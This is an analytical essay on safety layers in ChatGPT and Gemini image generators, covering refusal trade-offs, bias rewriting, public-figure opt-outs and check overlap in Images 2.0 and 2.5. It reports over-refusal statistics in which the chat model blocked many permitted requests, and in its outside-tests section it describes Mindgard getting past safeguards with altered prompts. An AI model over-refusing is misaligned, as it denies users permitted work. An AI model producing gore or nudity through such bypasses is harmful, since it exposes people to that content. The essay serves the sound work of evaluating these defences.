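For the first test, OpenAI recruited outside red teamers, who try to make a system fail so that its developer can fix it. They used jailbreaks and other tactics, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated evaluation. For the second, OpenAI generated thousands of artificial conversations from its own policies, some with uploaded images. The third used text prompts meant to reflect real use.

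OpenAI gave each version of the system two scores, each with a maximum of 1. The "not_unsafe" score is higher when the system produces less forbidden content, and the "not_overrefuse" score is higher when it refuses fewer permitted requests.

| Test set | Safe score without refusals | Safe score with refusals | Not over-refusing, without refusals | Not over-refusing, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
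| Human red teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human red-teaming data, letting ChatGPT refuse requests cut the unsafe rate from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If 1,000 conversations counted towards each score, the refusals would have prevented 16 unsafe results and blocked 85 acceptable ones. The ratio was worse on the automated set, where they would have prevented 6 unsafe results and blocked 69 acceptable ones.

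These figures measure how much refusals add when the other checks are already running. ChatGPT may have refused many harmful requests that the later checks would have stopped anyway, and those refusals do not improve the score. OpenAI did not test the chat model's refusals alone. The small gain is therefore good evidence that the layers overlap, but not that ChatGPT is bad at recognising harmful requests.

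On real-world scenarios, both effects were 0.003. OpenAI did not give the size of this set, so differences this small could be due to chance. The safe score also seems oddly low, since it means that a set based on real use produced forbidden content more often than conversations with people trying to cause it. OpenAI did not explain this, but it said the set included examples from across its safety categories, so it probably contained many more borderline requests than ordinary use does. The 7% unsafe rate should not be read as a rate for ChatGPT's users in general.

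The results for each kind of content show where the trade is steepest. These are from the human red-teaming data:

| Content | Examples | Safe score, without and with refusals | Not over-refusing, without and with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic | 364 | 0.971, 0.979 | 0.912, 0.884 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | 1,266 | 0.914, 0.952 | 0.917, 0.795 |
| Instructions for illicit activities | 25 | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.959, 0.959 |

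Refusals helped most with violent, abusive and hateful images, where they removed 44% of the remaining unsafe results. They also did the most harm there, because the system then refused a fifth of the permitted requests. OpenAI's policy is hard for the chat model to apply because it generally allows violence in art and fiction but tries to prevent photorealistic graphic violence in certain contexts. ChatGPT must decide before the image exists, from words that might describe either kind, while the output check can examine the image itself. The set of 25 examples on illicit activities is too small to support any conclusion. On the automated set, with 309 examples, refusals helped slightly but did somewhat more harm by blocking permitted requests.

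Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025) reports that ChatGPT readily produced Muppets and characters from *The Simpsons*, and turned the reporter's cat into a Pokémon card. But it would not put the reporter's mother-in-law on a joke magazine cover as the oldest woman to win the Indy 500, because that would portray "a real person in a fictional or exaggerated context". This explanation does not identify which layer blocked the request. If it was the chat model, this kind of refusal lowers the second score.

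The chat layer is still useful. It can stop a request before the user waits a minute for an image that would be blocked. Unlike a classifier, it can explain a refusal and suggest something else. It also still works if an attacker finds a weakness in the later checks, a benefit that would not appear in a test where those checks work normally. But these results suggest that OpenAI could reduce mistaken refusals by loosening the chat model's rules, with little loss of safety in ordinary use, as long as it kept the output check strong.

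An automated grader produced all of these scores, and it makes errors. The human red-teaming test replayed old conversations. A person who changes tactics after each refusal would probably succeed more often than these replays.

### People the prompt does not describe

With DALL-E 3, OpenAI had ChatGPT add a person's gender and descent to prompts that did not specify them. In the addendum, OpenAI compared the two generators on prompts such as "a doctor", making 20 pictures from each. The table shows the results for prompts about one person.

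| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of men | 86% | 79% |
| Pictures of people the classifier labelled white | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 pictures | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one racial category in 20 pictures | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI appears to have tested DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, with the rewriter in place, since a footnote mentions that the chat model sometimes made no tool call. A rewriter that gave every descent an equal chance could not have produced 90% white people. The DALL-E 3 figures therefore support the leaked copies in which the diversity rule had disappeared by early 2024, and make it unlikely that OpenAI had moved the same function elsewhere in the DALL-E 3 system.

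OpenAI also measured how evenly the pictures were divided, using Shannon entropy. If a share p of the pictures show one gender and the rest show the other, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone is the same gender. GPT-4o scored 0.27 for individuals, up from 0.17 for DALL-E 3. A set of 20 pictures showing 19 men and one woman would score 0.29. The overall split of 79% to 21% would score 0.74, so OpenAI presumably calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged. The low average means that many prompts almost always gave the same gender, though the whole collection was more mixed. Groups were much more balanced, scoring 0.95.

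GPT-4o did this without becoming less accurate about history. When a prompt named a group such as the Founding Fathers without specifying anyone's appearance, its pictures had the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. Willison thought this test looked like a response to Gemini's troubles the year before. OpenAI planned to improve the model further by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training. That approach would avoid the potato kings, because there would be no written rule about people for a language model to apply to vegetables. But it is harder for outsiders to inspect than a sentence in a system prompt.

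### Public figures and the opt-out

OpenAI's biggest policy change with GPT-4o was to allow pictures of adult public figures, under the same limits as edited photographs of anyone else. It had tried to prevent any image of a public figure with the DALL-E models. It still tried to block sexual, hateful and certain violent images of public figures, instructions for illicit activities, and realistic pictures of public figures who were children. Public figures could also opt out of being depicted.

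The new policy left little reason for the rewriter to remove names, since ChatGPT could not reliably draw the president a user had asked for if the rewriter replaced the name with a generic description of a politician. The change also ended the automatic protection that name removal had given lesser-known people who were not on OpenAI's blocklists. They would now have to find out that ChatGPT could draw them and then object.

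The rules on imitating artists also became simpler. ChatGPT refused requests for the style of a living artist, which OpenAI called a conservative approach. The leaked DALL-E rules had also covered studios and many dead artists. ChatGPT would now imitate Pixar or the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and Ghibli-style pictures spread so widely that the White House posted one.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the company's thinking two days after the launch in Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm. Jang gave several reasons:

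- Employees of an AI company should not decide what everyone else may create, and after each launch they discover good uses they had not imagined.
- Broad restrictions feel safe, but they make small everyday benefits, such as a funny meme, justify themselves against hypothetical disasters.
- When a company refuses too much, nobody sees the good things that people would otherwise have made.
- More precise technical controls had made looser rules practical.

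OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so it let anyone the model could depict opt out. Jang also said that earlier models had caused offence by refusing to make a person in a picture heavier or make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that something was wrong with looking that way. On minors, OpenAI chose the stricter option whenever it was in doubt.

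Chris Smith replied the next day in BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025). Smith welcomed some of the looser rules but objected to the one on public figures. Smith argued that cartoonists had never needed ChatGPT to mock politicians and that viewers can recognise a cartoon as satire, but that people could not tell the new fakes from real photographs. Smith also asked where the opt-out list was, how anyone could join it, and why OpenAI had not announced it before the launch, when people were already making pictures of celebrities.

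Jang's argument is strongest on the drawbacks of refusals, where the test results support it: the chat layer's extra caution blocked far more acceptable requests than it prevented unsafe images. It is weaker on consent, because an opt-out gives people control only if they know about it, and only after they use it. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, updated in July 2025, does link to a form, which answers Smith's question about where to go. But Kieran Lindsay, a researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), had already observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could.

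The same policy page forbids users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. ChatGPT cannot verify consent from an uploaded photo, so the rule mostly gives OpenAI grounds to act after a violation.

Willison (2025) was more sympathetic, and agreed with Jang's first reason in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. He wrote that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, it had felt as if San Francisco's cultural values were being pushed on the whole world, even though he related to those values.

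Politics may have influenced the change. TechCrunch's *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT’s safeguards around image creation* noted that it followed years of conservative complaints about censorship by technology companies. That same month, the Republican congressman Jim Jordan had sent OpenAI and other companies questions about possible collusion with the Biden administration. OpenAI had previously denied that its moderation changes were political and attributed them to a long-held belief in giving users more control. Both explanations could be true, and no public evidence shows how much each mattered.

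In practice, ChatGPT was stricter than the policy suggests. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (CJR, October 2025) reports that ChatGPT produced about half of them, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. The others may have opted out, or a check may have blocked the combination of a real person and a protest. The Tow Center did not establish which. Grok allowed all 15, and Meta's assistant declined only Taylor Swift.

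OpenAI chose the opposite default for Sora, its new video app. In the Tow Center's test, Sora depicted living people only if they had set up a "cameo", a likeness that others may use. OpenAI told CJR that hyperrealistic video and audio raised important concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. A realistic photograph raises similar concerns, so the two policies are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI judged video to be more convincing.

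Sora also tested the opt-out for historical figures. Fortune (2025) reported that users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI called disrespectful, and that the company then agreed with King's estate to strengthen its restrictions. OpenAI said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness, and that an estate could ask the company to stop such use. King's family got that control only after the videos had been made, which is the weakness Smith had identified in March.

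### Google's native models

Google took a similar approach with Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes an image model based on the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro. It accepts up to about a million tokens of text and images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes a later model that can put text and pictures in the same response. Google does not mention a tool call or a revised prompt in either card, so it is unclear whether the Gemini app rewrites requests before they reach the model, as reporters believed it did in 2024.

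The later Gemini models can instead run a thinking step before generating an image, and Google tested some with this feature on and off. People compared pairs of pictures from different models, and Google converted their choices into Elo ratings. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, thinking and web search together raised the rating for infographics from 1,074 to 1,114, a difference that means winning about 56% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. The rating for overall preference rose by only 6 points, which is about the margin of error. Extra work on a request seems to help most when the picture has to be factually right, although search may account for much of the gain on infographics.

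Google's comparisons with OpenAI also depend on the rewriter. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026), the entry rated highest for general pictures is labelled "GPT 2 Response API Low". This is presumably GPT Image 2 through the Responses API, where a chat model revises every prompt, so people were judging OpenAI's rewriter and generator together.

The cards contain much less safety information than OpenAI's addendum. Google lists six kinds of content it tries to prevent: child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and unsound medical advice. It also lists general methods, including filtered training data, further training and safety filters in the product. It does not report how often the image models produce forbidden pictures or refuse acceptable ones, or separate the effects of different safeguards. It refers readers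 to the underlying models' cards for more detail. The safety table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* covers replies to text and images, the tone of refusals, and unjustified refusals. Those tests assess what the model writes, so they do not measure whether it draws forbidden pictures.

In the cards, Google recommends the models for "historically accurate scenes", which is notable after the problems of February 2024. It reports ratings for factual accuracy, mostly in educational pictures and infographics, but no test similar to OpenAI's with the Founding Fathers.

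They also don't include a rule on public figures. Gemini had been one of the most restrictive systems in the Tow Center's tests until Google released a new image model in October 2025. After that, it made realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo. The Tow Center had to discover the change by testing prompts with those names.

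## Which checks catch disallowed images in ChatGPT in 2026

In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated April 21, 2026, OpenAI counted how many disallowed images the prompt check caught, how many the output check caught, and how many at least one of them caught. In its 2025 tests of GPT-4o, it had only measured how much the chat model's refusals added to the other layers, and how many acceptable requests they blocked. Readers can use the new counts to calculate how much the two checks overlap.

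### How OpenAI tested Images 2.0

Classifiers checked each request before generation. The safety reasoning model from 2025, since improved, then checked both the generator's inputs and the finished picture.

OpenAI tested 3,112 prompts designed to produce many kinds of forbidden pictures. It ran them in instant mode, the standard way of making a picture, and in thinking mode, where the system reasons about the request and can use tools first. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

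For every picture that broke the rules, OpenAI assessed separately whether the prompt check would have stopped the request and whether the output check would have stopped the picture. This tested both checks on the same cases, whereas in normal use a blocked prompt never produces a picture for the output check to assess.

In instant mode, the output check caught 598 violating pictures and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658 different pictures. Both checks caught 469 of these (598 + 529 − 658), the output check alone caught 129, and the prompt check alone caught 60.

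| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Both checks caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the output check caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt check caught | 60 | 49 |
| Neither check caught | 27 | 58 |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe outcomes, share of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

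The output check was stronger than the prompt check, but both helped. In instant mode, 27 forbidden pictures reached the user. Without the output check, 156 would have, and without the prompt check, 87 would have.

Two checks work best together when they miss different pictures. In instant mode, the output check missed 12.7% of the violating pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If those misses were unrelated, about 20 pictures would have gotten past both checks, not far below the actual 27. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. So there is little sign that the two checks share a large blind spot, at least on these prompts.

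This makes sense because the prompt can reveal a purpose that isn't visible in the picture, and the picture can contain things that nobody requested.

### Why recall fell in thinking mode

Thinking mode initially appears to perform worse because the two checks' combined recall fell by almost nine percentage points, and more than twice as many disallowed images got past both.

Part of the difference comes from the size of the test. The first run in thinking mode produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get enough for a reliable measurement. For every 1,000 pictures, instant mode produced about 220 that broke the rules, and the checks missed 9 of them. Thinking mode produced about 67, and the checks missed 8. The forbidden pictures that would have reached the user made up nearly the same share of all pictures in both modes, 0.87% in instant mode and 0.84%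 in thinking mode.

Recall can fall without either check getting worse. Suppose 1,000 hostile prompts produce 220 forbidden pictures in instant mode, of which 200 are obvious and 20 are borderline. The checks catch all the obvious pictures and half of the borderline ones, which is 210 out of 220, or 95%. In thinking mode, the model turns 150 of the obvious requests into permitted pictures but still produces the 20 borderline ones. The same checks now catch 60 out of 70, or 86%, even though ten forbidden pictures get through in each mode.

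OpenAI says, roughly, that there were fewer violating pictures because it trained the thinking model to turn hostile requests into safe ones. If the remaining pictures were harder to recognise, that would explain the lower recall, but OpenAI did not report whether they were.

The prompt check's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, much more than the output check's, which fell from 87.3% to 76.9%. This may be partly because the prompt check read text that the thinking model had already softened, which would have contained fewer suspicious words. Villa and colleagues found with DALL-E 3 that a rewriter could make a prompt's wording much milder while describing nearly the same scene. This explanation for the larger drop is a guess, because OpenAI does not specify whose text the prompt check read in this test.

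The thinking-mode figures are also less certain than the larger sample suggests, because a single prompt could have produced several of the 464 violating pictures. Some prompts must also have counted more often than others, since 6,944 is not a multiple of 3,112.

On these numbers, the extra step in thinking mode did little to reduce the forbidden pictures that users would see, because it mostly handled requests that the checks would have caught anyway. It did reduce blocking, since the checks would have withheld a violating picture in 21% of instant attempts and 6% of thinking attempts. Many more people would therefore have received a picture of some kind. The extra step would also limit the damage if someone found a way past the checks, because the system would produce fewer forbidden pictures.

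### Safe completion and the rewriting of 2023

OpenAI calls the technique behind this change safe completion, and had already used it for text answers in GPT-5. A request for an image of a gory car crash, for example, might produce a picture of damaged cars and an ambulance. OpenAI was still using the technique in October 2026, when its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included a section on safe completions and another on those for users under 18.

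OpenAI gave ChatGPT a similar safety task in 2023. When ChatGPT replaced Kim Jong-un with "A political leader" and kept the ukulele, the aim was also to turn a forbidden request into a permitted picture. But ChatGPT was then following written rules about particular subjects, such as names and brands, whereas the thinking model learned its behaviour in training. OpenAI tested the thinking model on every category of forbidden content the company tracks.

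Safe completions, like the training OpenAI planned for diversity in GPT-4o, should need fewer special cases than written rules, but they give outsiders less to inspect. OpenAI's card contains no examples of a request before and after a safe completion, so readers cannot judge how much of the original idea is kept.

The output check is important in both modes because both methods require a language model to predict what a picture will show, and 6.7% of the thinking model's attempts in 2026 still produced a forbidden picture.

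It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from safe completion itself. Thinking mode differs from instant mode in several ways, and OpenAI did not test a version that could reason and use tools but lacked safe-completion training. Even in instant mode, 78% of the prompts failed to produce a forbidden picture. The chat model may have softened some of those prompts, and the generator may have drawn others badly.

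### Images 2.5 in September 2026

OpenAI released two image models, Sunburst and Flare, with ChatGPT Images 2.5 and changed the checks. The Images 2.0 card described classifiers that examined a request before generation, but for 2.5 OpenAI described policy checks by a language model. It also added a combined analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts to detect malicious edits. An ordinary portrait and a short editing instruction may each look harmless when checked separately.

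The September test sorted every hostile prompt into one of three outcomes. The user got a safe picture, the system blocked the request, or the user would have seen an unsafe picture. These are the results for Sunburst, with the last outcome for Images 2.0 alongside:

| Content | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
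| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |

Flare showed an unsafe picture for 1.41% of all prompts. Both new models therefore showed unsafe pictures less often than Images 2.0, but no difference was statistically significant, either overall or for any kind of content. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts on which their results differ.

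On sexual prompts, OpenAI reported that the rate of unsafe pictures fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst. Those percentages fit a set of about 193 prompts, which would mean four unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst. Luck could easily produce that difference, but the test was also too small to rule out a real improvement, so whether the new checks helped remains an open question.

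Some of the other changes were significant. Both models produced more safe pictures and blocked fewer requests than Images 2.0. Flare produced a safe picture for 79.4% of the prompts, and Images 2.0 for 75.2%. The change was in the same direction as in thinking mode, but much smaller.

### Why sexual content and hate end differently

Sunburst blocked nearly nine in ten sexual prompts but drew a safe picture for nearly nine in ten hate prompts. Very few unsafe pictures got through in either category, so a total for unsafe pictures would not show this difference.

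OpenAI does not explain the contrast. One reason may be that its policies have allowed hateful symbols in educational or critical settings, so a generator can often keep the subject of a request and change how the picture treats it. A sexual request may have little left once the model removes the forbidden part. The sexual prompts may also have been more explicit, and so easier to stop before generation. Whether a picture is hateful also depends more on context than whether it is sexual, so the grader may have accepted some borderline hateful images.

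Wrongdoing prompts had the highest rate of unsafe pictures in the table, and the system blocked relatively few of these prompts. Among those that did not lead to a safe picture, about 22% led to an unsafe one that the user would have seen, compared with less than 1% for sexual prompts. To reduce the total number of unsafe pictures further, OpenAI could sensibly start with its checks on wrongdoing.

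The text in an image can also cause harm. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to make it produce infographics about dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert found that a few were accurate enough that they might help a novice. In response, OpenAI added a policy on biological risks, which the safety reasoning model applies to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. OpenAI tested the safety model on 772 images and described the results as comparable to those of its text safeguards, but did not report the recall.

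For Images 2.5, OpenAI had the generators write their working and an answer to a test question inside a picture, then graded only the answer. Neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk. OpenAI kept the stricter safeguards anyway, which seems wise given what the expert had found in April.

### What OpenAI's figures can support

In the April card, 0.87% of the pictures Images 2.0 made in instant mode were unsafe and got past both checks. In the September card, the figure was 1.64%. The increase does not show that the product became less safe, because OpenAI changed how it reported the results and may also have changed the prompts and safeguards.

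The categories also differ. In April, OpenAI had generated and graded the pictures itself, so it knew that all 658 its checks caught in instant mode were forbidden. In September, OpenAI counted a request as blocked if the user saw no picture, even if the system had never drawn one. Readers therefore cannot calculate recall for Images 2.5 from its card or repeat the analysis of overlapping checks.

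OpenAI designed the prompts behind both results to cause violations, so neither result is a rate for ordinary users. But even rare hostile requests add up at the 4 billion images a week OpenAI reported in November 2026. If one request in 10,000 resembled the September prompts, and each asked for one picture, Sunburst's failure rate would mean about 4,400 unsafe pictures a week. OpenAI's cards do not give the share of requests that are hostile, so the true number could be far higher or lower.

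A more basic limitation is that OpenAI chose the prompts, ran the system and graded the pictures itself. The grader could miss the same kinds of forbidden pictures as the output check. Those pictures would not be among the 685 violations, so the measured recall would be too high. Judging each picture ten times reduces random mistakes but does not solve this problem. OpenAI acknowledges that automated labels can be wrong, and that the findings apply only to a fixed set of prompts and the versions it tested.

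OpenAI also stopped reporting mistaken refusals, which it had measured for GPT-4o. Both 2026 tests consist of hostile prompts, so a system that blocked every request would get a perfect safety score. A safe picture counts as a success even if it is nothing like what the user wanted.

Developers evidently still worried about mistaken blocks. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that GPT Image 2 was refusing acceptable requests through the API even with moderation set to low. One blocked prompt described two women in goth make-up and leotards hosting an aerobics show. According to the error message, the output check had found sexual content. The developer could not tell whether the image was too revealing or the check was wrong.

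According to the thread's title, the same kind of request always worked in ChatGPT. The two products may have used different thresholds, or ChatGPT's rewriting may have led to a milder picture. One complaint is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but OpenAI could run a set of harmless prompts through the same checks and publish how many they block.

### Tests from outside the company

In 2026, Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, got ChatGPT to produce images of gore, sexual posing and nudity by slightly altering a popular prompt for making funny pictures. OpenAI's averages do not show this failure. A BBC investigation reported it in June. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* carries the BBC's report, which does not include the wording of the prompt.

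Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, was particularly concerned that the prompt did not ask for any specific subject. The system added the violence itself, so a check on the user's words would have had little to detect. Two later checks could still have stopped the pictures, one on the text the chat model sent to the generator and one on the finished image, but several of the pictures got past both.

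ChatGPT also gave some of the pictures grim titles that matched what they showed. The titles suggest that a language model in the system described the scenes in words, though it may have done so only after the images were made. If the chat model put those scenes in its prompts, then rewriting, which was once supposed to remove harmful content, had introduced it. Shane Jones's "car accident" example from 2024 raised the same possibility with Copilot Designer.

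Mindgard said it had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Mindgard believed someone had then tried to block the prompt, but found the block easy to get around. Small changes also defeated the safeguards that OpenAI added after the BBC contacted it. After OpenAI said it had fixed one way to put a real person's face into a nude picture, the researchers demonstrated another. OpenAI's combined check of pictures and prompts was meant to catch such malicious edits in September, but no one has publicly tested whether it stops the new method.

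Mindgard makes money by finding such failures, but the BBC saw some of the pictures itself, so there is little doubt that the problem was real. How often it occurred is unclear. Capital FM doesn't give the number of attempts, and it names the chat model, GPT-5.4, but not the image generator. The findings therefore don't contradict the 99% in OpenAI's April card. They show that a system can have a high average on a fixed set of prompts and still fail repeatedly on one prompt, and that such a prompt may spread because people find it amusing.

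A benchmark of two rival systems gives some outside support for rewriting prompts instead of only blocking them. *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro altered prompts to make its pictures safer, while Seedream relied on blocking, and requests that got past its filters tended to produce highly toxic pictures. The systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to rewriting, and both did poorly on violent and disturbing content.

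These percentages also cannot be used to rank either system against ChatGPT, because the prompts and graders were different. For a fair comparison, an outside group would need to run the same hostile and harmless prompts through each product and grade the pictures without using any of the companies' own safety models.

### Images 2.6

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card covering the new version's safety evaluations and safeguards. The update added two formats that the output check has to handle. Users can now make GIFs, and an animation can show an action that no single frame makes clear. The API can also produce SVG files, which contain written instructions for drawing shapes, so a check designed for ordinary pictures has to convert them to images before inspecting them. The April and September tests did not include results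 for either format.

Developers can also choose how much the image model plans before it draws, and the default is high. OpenAI recommends more planning for dense text and complicated layouts, but warns that it can introduce unwanted changes. People who asked DALL-E 3 for a simple sunflower complained that the rewriter did this too.

Later in November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card specifically for its classifier of child sexual abuse images. It covers how the classifier performed in offline tests, in actual use and across demographic groups. The earlier cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mentioned extra evaluations concerning minors but did not report those results separately.
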